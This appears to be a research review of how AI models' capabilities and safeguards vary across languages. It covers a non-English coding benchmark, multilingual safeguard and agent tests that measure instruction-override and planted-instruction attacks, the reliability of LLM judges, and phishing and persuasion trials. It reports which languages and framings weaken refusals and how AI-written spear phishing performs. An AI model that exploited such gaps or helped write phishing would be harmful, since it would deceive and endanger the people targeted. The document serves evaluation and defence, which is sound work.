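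Kim and colleagues claim that results on their benchmark don't follow the rankings on general coding benchmarks. These two columns give that claim little support. The same models come first and last in both, and the four in between are within 3 points of each other in English, or two or three tasks. GPT-5.4 falls much further than the rest, but Vals AI ran it at its highest reasoning setting, while LILT used the default.

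Newer models are better evidence for the claim. LILT's online leaderboard, which now covers 324 tasks, ranks Claude Opus 5 first with 73.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 64.5%. On the English tasks in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly ahead, with 85.8% against 84.6%. An evaluator could not have predicted from the English scores which of these two models copes better with non-English systems.

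### Scores by language

These are the paper's results for the three best models, ordered by their average:

| Language | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 69.3% | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| Spanish | 74.0% | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| Serbian | 72.7% | 66.0% | 61.3% |
| Czech | 60.7% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| Arabic | 69.3% | 62.7% | 59.3% |
| Chinese | 53.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Japanese | 70.7% | 57.3% | 52.7% |
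| Korean | 58.0% | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| German | 51.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Hindi | 51.3% | 52.0% | 52.7% |

This ranking doesn't show how well the models know each language. German is second from last, although models have far more German text to learn from than Serbian. The German tasks include assigning the right rate of sales tax to products with misleading compound names, and looking up exact sentences in the civil code. Seventeen of the 30 German tasks are in the cultural category, compared with 5 of the Serbian ones. But the Czech set also has 17, and models did much better on it, so the mix of categories can't fully explain German's position.

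Chance in the choice of tasks matters too. With 30 tasks, five attempts at each and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error of a score is

if all 150 attempts are independent: √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 150) ≈ 4 percentage points

if all five attempts at a task turn out the same: √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 30) ≈ 9 percentage points

The standard error is probably closer to the higher figure. LILT (2026) held a six-day contest to write similar tasks, and on 86% of them Claude Opus 4.6 either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. A standard error of that size could produce much of the spread in the table even if language made no difference.

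### The same tasks with English instructions

The most useful experiment in the paper changes the instruction language and keeps everything else the same. Kim and colleagues took the 30 German, 30 Hindi and 30 Chinese tasks and gave the three best models the English translation of each instruction. The files, the system and the tests stayed as they were. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed with English instructions:

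| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.7 | −3.3 | +4.0 |
| Hindi | +1.3 | +6.7 | −5.3 |
| Chinese | −0.7 | −4.0 | −6.7 |

English instructions raised the score in four of the nine comparisons and lowered it in five. Even the changes of nearly 7 points could be noise, since the standard error of a single comparison could be as large as 5.7 points. On average, English instructions lowered the score by 0.8 points, with a standard error of at most about 2. A consistent effect of more than 3 or 4 points from the instruction language would probably have shown up on these tasks.

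This agrees with the small gap that Hofman and colleagues found when they translated bug reports. The evidence here is cleaner because native speakers wrote the originals, so any translation errors would hurt performance in English. Still, the experiment covers only three languages, and the gap might be much larger for requests in Swahili or Telugu.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the hard part is working with local data under local rules. That is likely, but the experiment doesn't measure it directly because the environment language never changed. They would have needed to run the same tasks on an English system as well to measure how much the environment adds to the difficulty.

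LILT's earlier article, *The Hidden AI Coding Gap*, comes closer to such a comparison. In its Korean example, models had to write payment notifications from a log. Some Korean particles (short endings that mark a noun's role) change form depending on whether the noun ends in a consonant or a vowel, so the program has to check each noun's last letter. In the Arabic example, they had to draw a labelled bar chart from a file in an old encoding. LILT gave each model five attempts at each task and at an English counterpart:

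| Model | Korean | English counterpart | Arabic | English counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

In these examples, both the instruction and the data changed. Changing only the instruction made little difference in the larger set of tasks, so most of the drop here probably comes from the data and the rules for handling it. But LILT picked these two tasks to illustrate failures, so they can't show how large the drop would be on a typical system. They also show why tasks are hard to match across languages. The Korean program has to do something the English one doesn't, so it is harder for anyone to write.

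### More reasoning

Kim and colleagues also tested whether more computation would help. They ran the same three models with reasoning switched on and off, without a time limit, on 19 of LILT's hard tasks and 19 hard English tasks. (Gemini can't switch reasoning off entirely, so they used its lowest setting.)

Reasoning improved GPT-5.5's results but had no statistically significant effect on the other two models. With reasoning on, the models wrote 1.4 to 2.7 times as many tokens. They scored 60.0% to 65.3% on the English tasks and 10.5% to 35.8% on LILT's. Scores on some German and Hindi tasks stayed at zero.

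Much of this large contrast comes from how the tasks were labelled. LILT called a task hard if its six models together solved it less than a third of the time. The three models in this experiment were among those six, so their low scores on these tasks are to be expected. On the same scale, tasks that models solve 60% of the time would count as medium, so the "hard" English tasks were much easier for these models.

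If a model doesn't know that Czech treats "ch" as a single letter, thinking for longer won't necessarily reveal it, and no error message will point to the mistake. Kim and colleagues didn't tell the models about the local rule, which would have been a better test of whether missing knowledge caused the weaker result.

### Which parts of an attack resemble these tasks

An intruder in a company's network often has to make sense of what is there, and that work can resemble LILT's tasks. An agent may need to read old files in the right encoding, work out which records are recent, or match a Cyrillic name in a Serbian staff list with an account name in Latin letters. The museum exercise included a small normalisation problem, since the passphrase had to be in lowercase and without accents. Local text handling can also contain a weakness, for example if one part of a website treats two spellings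 of a username as the same person and another part does not.

LILT's tasks don't cover the other parts of an intrusion, such as finding a flaw in a program, exploiting it, gaining further access or avoiding notice, and they include no defenders. The English benchmark includes some security tasks, according to Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page, but security is not one of LILT's categories. Many of the cultural tasks, such as typesetting Czech or dividing up a heating bill, have little to do with attacks.

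LILT's scoring is also stricter than an attack would require. Its tests run the agent's program on new inputs and check rare cases, because a company needs software that works every time. An intruder may need only one correct name or one readable file. A script that garbles 5% of the names in a database would fail LILT's test but might still be good enough for an attacker. The failure rates therefore probably overstate how much a non-English system would hinder an agent, at least where the agent can make a few wrong guesses without failing.

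Outsiders can't check most of this because LILT has published only a sample of the tasks. LILT also has a commercial interest in low scores. It invites readers of its announcement to get in touch about the full set (LILT, 2026).

The benchmark also assumes that users don't state the local rules in their prompts. A Turkish attacker would know that Turkish has both a dotted and a dotless i and could mention this in the prompt, while a foreign attacker would depend on the model to account for it. The scores may therefore be a better measure of how much a model can help people attack organisations in countries they don't know than of how much it can help local attackers.

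## Separating unwillingness from inability across languages

LILT's coding tasks are harmless, so a low score on them almost always means that the model failed. On a harmful task, a low score could also mean that the model refused, or that it succeeded and the grader didn't notice. If the grader never mistakes a failure for a success, then

recorded score = share of tasks attempted × share of attempts that succeed × share of successes the grader recognises

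In this invented example, three different changes each halve the English score:

| | Attempted | Succeeded, of attempts | Recognised by the grader | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 75% | 100% | 60% |
| Korean, more refusals | 40% | 75% | 100% | 30% |
| Korean, less skill | 80% | 37.5% | 100% | 30% |
| Korean, worse grading | 80% | 75% | 50% | 30% |

In the second row, the model is more cautious in Korean than in English. In the third, it is equally willing in both languages, and its score will rise as its Korean improves. In the last row, it is equally dangerous in both languages.

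Language could affect all three factors. Much of models' refusal training is in English, models understand some languages better than others, and an LLM judge, like the model it grades, can misread text in some languages.

The evidence here comes from tests of safeguards, which mostly measure willingness. None measures how well a model can attack computer systems. The tests count safe answers, so a model can also score well by misunderstanding a harmful request.

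### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led a test of safeguards in the other half of the exercise in which the UK ran Cybench with translated prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* how two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, responded in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.

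An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did nothing to enable harm. Human annotators made the final judgments, and a third model graded the same answers for comparison. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's (the results don't show which model had which average). In every language, both models stayed within about 10–15% of their English results.

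The differences were larger for some kinds of harm. In the Japanese institute's tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

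Over all the prompts, the gap between French and English was only about 1% for both models, but this average hid larger differences between kinds of prompt. The models did 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points better in English on attempts to override their instructions. If every prompt counts equally, the 36 privacy prompts can't offset the 251 override attempts, so French was probably slightly ahead on some of the other prompts too. An evaluator interested in misuse by determined attackers would care more about the override attempts than about the average.

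Some answers were safe only because the model had misunderstood the prompt. In one French test, a model had to decode a question on a topic that its instructions told it to avoid. It decoded the question incorrectly, produced an unrelated one about geography, and passed. When asked in English about creating malware, one model explained that this was unethical. In Farsi, it gave general information about software development without mentioning malware. Neither answer helps an attacker, but only the English one is evidence that the model recognised the request. In Kiswahili, models sometimes repeated the prompt or answered a different question.

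Models also sometimes answered in a different language from the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and 62% of the outputs in one Japanese test were in English. A score for "Japanese" therefore covers many answers in English.

### When the graders disagree

Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. They attribute the rest to how annotators graded the answers. In one case, a prompt asked how a fictional agent had disabled copyright enforcement. The English and French answers were similar, but the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on and the English annotator didn't. The model would appear less safe in French even though it had behaved the same way in both languages.

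The LLM judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). These rates don't show what the judge got wrong. In French, for example, it agreed with people 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and most of its disagreements were about whether the answer was a refusal.

The Japanese institute published enough detail to separate these two kinds of error. Each model gave 400 answers:

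| | People | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| First model, refusals | 38.0% | 16.8% |
| First model, unacceptable answers | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Second model, refusals | 56.0% | 37.5% |
| Second model, unacceptable answers | 7.5% | 2.8% |

The judge missed about half of the first model's harmful answers and almost two thirds of the second's. It also missed more than half of the first model's refusals and about a third of the second's. It never marked an answer unacceptable if the annotators accepted it. But the annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

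Indirect refusals are one source of error by the judge. Refusals in Farsi often began with an explanation and stated the refusal later or not at all, and the judge detected only those that stated it first. In Kiswahili, the judge found more refusals than people did overall, but it missed one that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Correcting every language by the same amount would therefore not work.

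### Agents asked to commit fraud or leak data

In July 2025, UK AISI and its partner institutes moved from chat to agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They gave the tasks to a large closed model and a smaller open one, with simulated tools for jobs such as sending email or moving money. The tests measured whether the agents behaved safely, and "safe" meant something different for each type of task:

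| Type of task | Number | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | Refusing outright | Carrying out all or part of it |
| Harmless request, with a harmful instruction planted in what the agent reads | 38 | The planted instruction has no effect | Following it, or refusing the harmless request |
| Harmless request that is easy to handle unsafely | 25 | Doing it safely, or asking for clarification | Causing harm, refusing, or being unable to do it |

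Lack of skill affects the result differently in each type of task. An agent that can't use its tools fails the third type, but it may pass the second because it fails to carry out the planted instruction. If it attempts a harmful request and gets stuck halfway, it gets the same score as an agent that finishes.

The larger model passed between about 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller model between 14% and 35%. The larger model did best in English, but the smaller one did better in French (35%) than in English (24%). Each agent ran once per language, and a difference of 2 points is about three tasks.

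Agents often failed for reasons unrelated to safety. Around 30% of the benign tasks in English failed in execution, and the rate in Hindi was similar. Translation made some tools harder to use. In one Hindi task, a tool needed an exact match for people's names. One agent translated the names into English and failed, while another left them in Hindi and succeeded.

The Canadian annotators found that weaker skill had its clearest effect in Farsi. The smaller model's pass rate on tasks about sensitive information was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English, and both models seemed better at withstanding planted instructions. But tools also failed much more often in Farsi, and agents that started something harmful often finished it in English but got only partway in Farsi. The annotators concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi, not safer, and expect them to become less safe as their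 Farsi improves. Some of the tool failures may have come from the translation of the tools, in which case a better test would remove those failures without any change in the model.

### Recording completed harm and tool use

France's institute proposed a change to the LLM judge's instructions that would help separate unwillingness from inability. The original instructions told the judge to identify the type of task and then choose an outcome. The institute dropped the first step, because the type is already known, and added a question about whether the agent's tool calls had failed. Evaluators can then report how often an agent completes a harmful request separately from how often its tools work.

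Suppose an agent receives 100 harmful requests in each of two languages, with these invented results:

| | English | Farsi |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50 | 40 |
| Started, but a tool call failed | 5 | 40 |
| Completed | 45 | 20 |

Under the original pass rate, the agent is less safe in Farsi (40% against 50%), but counting completed harm makes Farsi look safer (20% against 45%). Both measures are correct. They differ because the agent refuses less often in Farsi, but tool failures keep it from completing as many harmful tasks. Reporting only completed harm would hide the weaker refusals, which would start to matter once the tools worked.

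France tried the new instructions on another model as a proof of concept. The instructions still depend on the judge understanding what happened, which was a serious problem in this exercise.

### LLM judges on agent tasks

UK AISI and its partners compared two LLM judges with human annotators. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the annotators in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. Both disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. On the Hindi tasks about sensitive information, the weaker judge, which its developer says supports only English, disagreed 52% of the time, no better than chance.

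The judges were usually too lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but a judge might pass it. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than people.

Errors like these can change the size of a language gap, or even its direction. The Japanese institute had people and one of the judges grade the same runs. Each gap in this table is the share of tasks passed in English minus the share passed in Japanese:

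| Agent and type of task | Gap according to people | Gap according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent, harmful requests | 5 points | 8 points |
| Weaker agent, harmful requests | 6 points | 19 points |
| Stronger agent, planted instructions | 8 points | −3 points |
| Weaker agent, planted instructions | −5 points | 3 points |

The judge tripled one gap and reversed two others. The last two rows cover only 38 tasks each, so even their human figures are rough.

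Human grading is also hard to compare across countries. The Kenyan institute, grading in Kiswahili, passed the larger model on all 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions. Japanese annotators, grading what appear to be the same 13 tasks in English, passed neither model on more than 4. The model may have overlooked instructions in Kiswahili that it would have followed in English, or the two teams may have applied the rules differently. The pass rates don't show which explanation is right.

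### Moving national-security prompts to Korea

Translating a prompt leaves its setting unchanged. A prompt about an American military site is still about America when translated into Korean, so a model might react to the language, the country or the combination. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI and Korea's AI Safety Institute, varies language and country separately.

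The benchmark has 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime, and sensitive military or infrastructure information. Only a small part of it covers cybercrime. Because the models only write answers, it measures their willingness and the harmfulness of their text, not their ability to carry out an attack.

Of these requests, 565 mention no particular country and come in English and Korean. The other 670 come in four versions that combine either language with an American or a Korean setting. Native speakers adapted the requests by replacing American institutions, people and places with comparable Korean ones.

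Each request has its own list of about six kinds of harmful content, with weights from 1 to 3 for severity. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise,

risk score = 100 × (total weight of the harmful items in the answer ÷ total weight of all items)

If the items have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the answer contains only the second, it scores 33.

Lee and colleagues tested ten general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and four models built by Korean companies. The 14 models' average scores ranged from 6 to 51. Switching the language to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and switching the setting to Korea lowered it by about 4. Mistral Large 3 had the largest language effect, at 28 points. For two of the Korean models, the language effect was about 7 points smaller when the setting was also Korean, so a test that only translated American prompts would have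 overstated the effect.

The researchers had expected the Korean setting to produce more harmful answers. Other studies, including one that compared prompts adapted to Korea with direct translations, have found that translation or local adaptation weakens safeguards.

More frequent refusals explain part of the lower scores in Korean. Refusal rates were about 7 points higher in Korean for both open and closed models. That might account for the 4.0-point drop among closed models, but not for the full 13.7-point drop among open ones. Some models refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean, so part of the increase in refusals came from general caution rather than better detection of dangerous requests.

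When Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean. The models may have withheld more in Korean, or they may have known less or expressed it less well. Comparing the quality of answers to the harmless requests could help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers used those requests to count refusals instead. Excluding refusals also leaves a different mix of requests in each language, which may affect the comparison.

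The LLM judges were less reliable in Korean too. The researchers used panels of three judges and measured accuracy with F1, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect grader. The panel that did best on the original English answers had an F1 of 0.88 on those answers but 0.75 on the fully Korean version. The researchers chose the final panel for consistency, and its F1 stayed between 0.78 and 0.86 across the four versions. People who graded a sample of answers from five models also found less harm in Korean, so grading errors alone don't explain the result.

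### The same requests in plain language

The original prompts used elaborate wording meant to get past refusals, and experts had refined this wording by testing it on American models. It may have worked best in English and become less effective when translated. To check, Lee and colleagues rewrote every request as one or two plain sentences and counted how often the models complied.

The models complied only 9.6% of the time on average, and the average effect of Korean shrank to about 0.9 points. But the five closed general models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while the five open ones complied 6.0 points more often. Two of the four Korean models complied less in Korean, by 7 and 15 points, and the other two barely changed.

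Much of the open models' apparent caution in Korean came from how the original prompts were written, while the closed models' caution seems to be partly a response to the language itself. The fall from 10 points to 0.9 is less dramatic than it looks, because the two experiments use different scores and a model that complies 9.6% of the time can't drop by 10 points. For the closed models, 4.5 points might be a large share of their already low compliance.

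### Looking for causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes more systematically in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (This Zhang is not the lead author of *Cybench*.) They gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of models from five companies, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. The prompts cover harm in general and test only willingness.

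They analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Here, the "students" are models and a correct answer is a safe one:

probability of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols stand for possible sources of a safe or unsafe answer:

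- θ is how safe the model is overall, and δ is how much that changes in a particular language.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, and γ is how much harder the language makes prompts in general.
- τ is any further difficulty that this prompt has in this language, for instance because of a bad translation.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

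In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. With the statistical model's estimates, a prompt that is unusually hard in Swahili no longer makes every language model look unsafe in Swahili.

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of English prompts but 12.3% of Bengali ones. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with earlier research.

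The number 22 overstates how many models are least safe in English. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, most of them run at four sampling settings, so the 22 probably represent six or seven models. They include all four DeepSeek configurations, which gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time overall, leaving little room for a meaningful difference between languages. In a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, this time including eight of OpenAI's.

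Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages because it hadn't understood the prompts. An LLM judge found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of responses, and correcting for them changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 1%. Grok remained 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in the low-resource languages. The Canadian annotators saw a different result in Farsi, but the agents they reviewed ran on different models and had to use tools as well as understand requests.

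Translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in τ, the difficulty specific to a prompt and language. Bad translations did matter for individual prompts, as when "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". The average τ was 0.58 for poorly translated prompts and 0.13 for good ones. For an otherwise average prompt (α = 1, β and γ = 0) and a model with θ = 1, a poor translation lowers the chance of a safe answer from about 71% to 60%. The overall effect was small because native speakers rated only 40 of 945 translations as poor.

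In the GAIA research tasks, by contrast, correcting the translations removed more than half of the language gap. A likely reason is that an agent needs every detail to find the right answer, while a model can often correctly refuse a request based on the gist alone.

Culture may explain some of the remaining outliers. Native speakers looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned things specific to the United States, such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in translation. Extreme values were also more common for prompts about theft and weapons than for prompts about abstract topics such as discrimination.

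Models more often refused a prompt on one attempt and answered it on another in low-resource languages. The two joint exercises ran their safeguard tests only once per language, so their scores for languages such as Telugu and Kiswahili are probably noisier than those for English.

The LLM judge, GPT-5.2, did much better here than the judge in the agent tests, agreeing with people on whether an answer was safe 93–97% of the time. It was a newer model, and a chat answer is easier to grade than a long series of tool calls. But the people checking it used Google Translate for most of the languages, so they and the judge could have missed the same subtleties.

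Zhang and colleagues don't know why some models do worse in English. The prompts were written in English and might work better in that language. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the second set of prompts, translated by a different method, gave a similar result. The Korean experiment is a reason not to rule it out, because open models that had seemed more cautious in Korean no longer did once the requests were plain.

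## Phishing and persuasion outside English

Phishing messages deceive people into clicking a link, opening a harmful file or giving away a password. An exploit for a software flaw works the same way whatever language the victim speaks, but a phishing message works only if its reader believes it. Writing convincing messages in the victim's language is therefore part of offensive cyber capability.

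A phishing message needs correct grammar and the right register, the level of formality that suits the sender and the reader. Japanese and Korean build formality into their verbs, so a grammatical sentence can still sound wrong coming from a colleague or a bank. The message also has to match how local institutions work and how they normally contact people. Mistakes are harder to correct than in a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, because a recipient who notices an odd phrase will often delete the email.

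These demands are greatest in spear phishing, which tailors each message to one person. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) notes that attackers working by hand have to research their targets and understand their native language and computer systems. A model that could do this equally well in every language would let attackers reach people they could not write to before.

### Simulated victims

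*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta, 2024) tested spear phishing on simulated victims. A language model generated a profile for each victim, with an occupation, interests, a locale and a cultural background. A model then played the victim in a conversation while the model under test tried to persuade them to do something unsafe. An LLM judge graded 250 conversations for each model tested.

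Four people also graded 10 conversations per model on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model was which. GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 2.9, Llama 3 405B 2.6 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.5. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.89. The team used versions of Llama without safety training so that refusals wouldn't affect the scores.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people. Their procedure doesn't compare languages, but the problem would be worse if it did, because the simulated victim also handles some languages less well than others. If it overlooks a clumsy phrase that any Korean reader would notice, the attacking model gets too high a score in Korean.

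### Trials that count clicks

The models in that test are long out of date, and newer studies measure how real people respond. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. Emails written entirely by AI had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI with human help and 12% for the control emails. With roughly 25 people in each group, the standard error of a click rate near 54% is about 10 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference between the AI and the experts.

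Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a far larger trial on 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The trial was part of the university's security training, so staff knew a phishing exercise was coming but could not opt out. The administration and staff council approved the training, and the researchers counted clicks anonymously.

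| Emails | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by the number of emails sent.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalising emails with language models almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because only staff with public information online received personalised emails, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. Among staff with public information, 32 of the 547 who received a generic email clicked, or 5.9%. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.8 times as high.

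In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, the models did less than half as well as a person, whereas Heiding and colleagues found no difference between the two. Czybik and colleagues used small models that they could run themselves, and they expect more capable models to do better.

These trials come closer than any simulation to measuring offensive capability, although a click is only the first step of an intrusion. Neither shows how well the skill transfers between languages. The four groups in the smaller trial differed in who wrote the emails. At Braunschweig, the personalised emails were in English or the local language, and the generic model-written email was in both, but the paper doesn't break down the clicks by language. Such a breakdown would be unreliable anyway, because the language depended on what the recipient seemed to prefer, and staff who prefer English may differ in other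 ways, such as how long they have worked there.

No phishing trial found so far compares model-written messages in two languages. Such a trial would need a human-written baseline in each language to separate the model's skill from how easily the readers are fooled. Suppose a model's emails fool 10% of English readers and 5% of Korean readers, for a transfer ratio of 0.5. If emails written by native speakers fool 20% of the English readers and 10% of the Korean readers, the model does half as well as a person in both languages, and the Korean readers are harder to fool.

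### Persuasion in more than one language

A few studies compare how persuasive language models are in different languages. Persuasion is a proxy for phishing because both require convincing writing, but phishing also requires passing for someone else.

The most useful of these studies, *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), tested real donors. The researchers collected adverts for the wildlife charity WWF in English and Spanish, some written by people alone, some by people with help from Llama 3.1 8B, and some by the model alone. They then gave 720 people in the United States £1.50 each to divide between themselves and the charity after reading a text in their native language. One group read WWF's own mission statement, in English, as a baseline.

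Donations averaged £0.72 and did not differ significantly between the groups. In separate benchmarks, the model was clearly worse in Spanish than in English at following instructions and writing persuasive text, but this had no visible effect on donations. However, the experiment had little chance of detecting such an effect. The mission statement raised about as much as the adverts, so the quality of the writing hardly seems to have mattered. The groups were also small, with 80 people in each. About 79% of people donated, and the true share would have to differ by about 18 percentage points between two groups for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

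Readers' beliefs about the author may have mattered more. Spanish-speaking women who thought AI had written the advert gave £0.73 on average, compared with £0.94 for those who thought a person had. Readers were poor at telling the difference, and 42% of those who saw an advert written entirely by the model thought a person wrote it. The effect of belief on donations appeared clearly in only one subgroup, and the researchers didn't control what people believed, so the finding needs replication. If it replicates, fluent text could still fail to persuade readers who suspect a machine wrote it, and the size of this effect could vary between groups of speakers.

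Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, ran the same persuasion test on simulated people in Japanese and English. GPT-4o tried to persuade 300 characters, also played by GPT-4o, to donate to Save the Children. The characters were based on real participants in an earlier study. A smaller model judged whether each character had clearly agreed to donate within ten turns.

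In Japanese, five versions of the persuading agent succeeded between 55% and 83% of the time. All five did worse in English, the language GPT-4o knows best. Nozue and colleagues suspect that the simulated people behave differently in the two languages, since the Japanese ones seemed more open to persuasion and the English ones mostly stuck to their original position. The judge might also have mistaken polite Japanese replies for agreement, though the researchers didn't test this. Under either explanation, the gap reflects the simulation more than GPT-4o's ability to persuade in each language.

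In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models negotiated with each other. They accepted offers 93% of the time in English, 88% in Hindi, and significantly less often in Gujarati and Punjabi. Negotiations were also shortest in English. But both sides changed language together, so a lower acceptance rate could mean that the offers were less convincing, or that the models receiving them were harder to persuade or understood less. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) covers 16 languages, including English, but it uses an LLM judge to compare the style of the texts and doesn't measure their effect on readers.

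*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports larger experiments on people, in which chatbots argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and had significant effects on voters' preferences. In the American experiment, support moved by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The Polish experiment may be the best evidence of model persuasion outside English, if the chats were in Polish, which the abstract doesn't specify. Because the election and the voters also differed, comparing it with the American experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of language. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, whereas phishing depends on the reader not knowing.

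The evidence on AI persuasion in English is changing quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, mostly from English-speaking countries, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. The comparisons between English and Spanish or Japanese used models from 2024, so they can't show whether this newer ability carries over to other languages.

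### Did Japan lose a language barrier?

Security companies often claim that the Japanese language once protected Japan and that generative AI removed this protection. Proofpoint, an American email security company, has made the claim repeatedly. One of its executives says in The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten* that models now supply the cultural context as well as the language. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) similarly states in its introduction that attackers can now produce good text in many languages for almost nothing, but this is background to the study, not one of its results.

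The claim is plausible because current models do almost as well in Japanese as in English on general knowledge tests, and an attacker who knows no Japanese can now get a fluent email without paying a translator. But the usual evidence is email volume, which is a poor measure of what models contributed.

The best-known figure comes from The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025). Proofpoint counted 770 million scam emails that month but analysed only the 240 million with sender data, of which 81.4%, or about 195 million, targeted Japanese speakers. Japan's share of all 770 million could be anywhere from 25% to 94%, depending on where the other 530 million went. Proofpoint also counts only the emails it can see.

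The timing doesn't fit the claim very well. According to The Sun's *Over 80% of global scam emails targeted Japan in May* (2025), the surge began around February 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Monthly totals stayed between 100 and 200 million until 2025, when they passed 500 million. Something else must have started the rise, though better models could have contributed to the later jump.

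Proofpoint's own *CoGUI phish kit targets Japan* points to another cause. It attributes much of the activity to a phishing kit, a ready-made set of tools for running such campaigns, which Chinese-speaking criminals use to impersonate well-known companies. eSecurity Planet's *Chinese Hackers Flood Japan with 580 Million Phishing Emails Using ‘CoGUI’ Kit* (2025) reports that the kit sent more than 580 million emails between January and April 2025. Japan's Financial Services Agency has also reported phishing campaigns that led to thefts. These reports are good evidence that the attacks were real and harmful, but they don't show who or what wrote the emails.

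Bulk phishing doesn't require much writing. A gang can send one convincing Japanese message millions of times, and could have paid someone to write it long before language models existed. A model's language skills should matter more when every message has to be different, as in spear phishing or a conversation with the victim. If models removed the language barrier, those attacks should have increased more than bulk email. Native speakers who compare old and new phishing emails without seeing the dates should also find the new ones more natural. The volume figures come without either kind of evidence. Proofpoint also has a commercial interest in the claim. One of its senior executives told Computer Weekly that its business was growing three times as fast in the region as worldwide, and linked this growth to changes in the threats.

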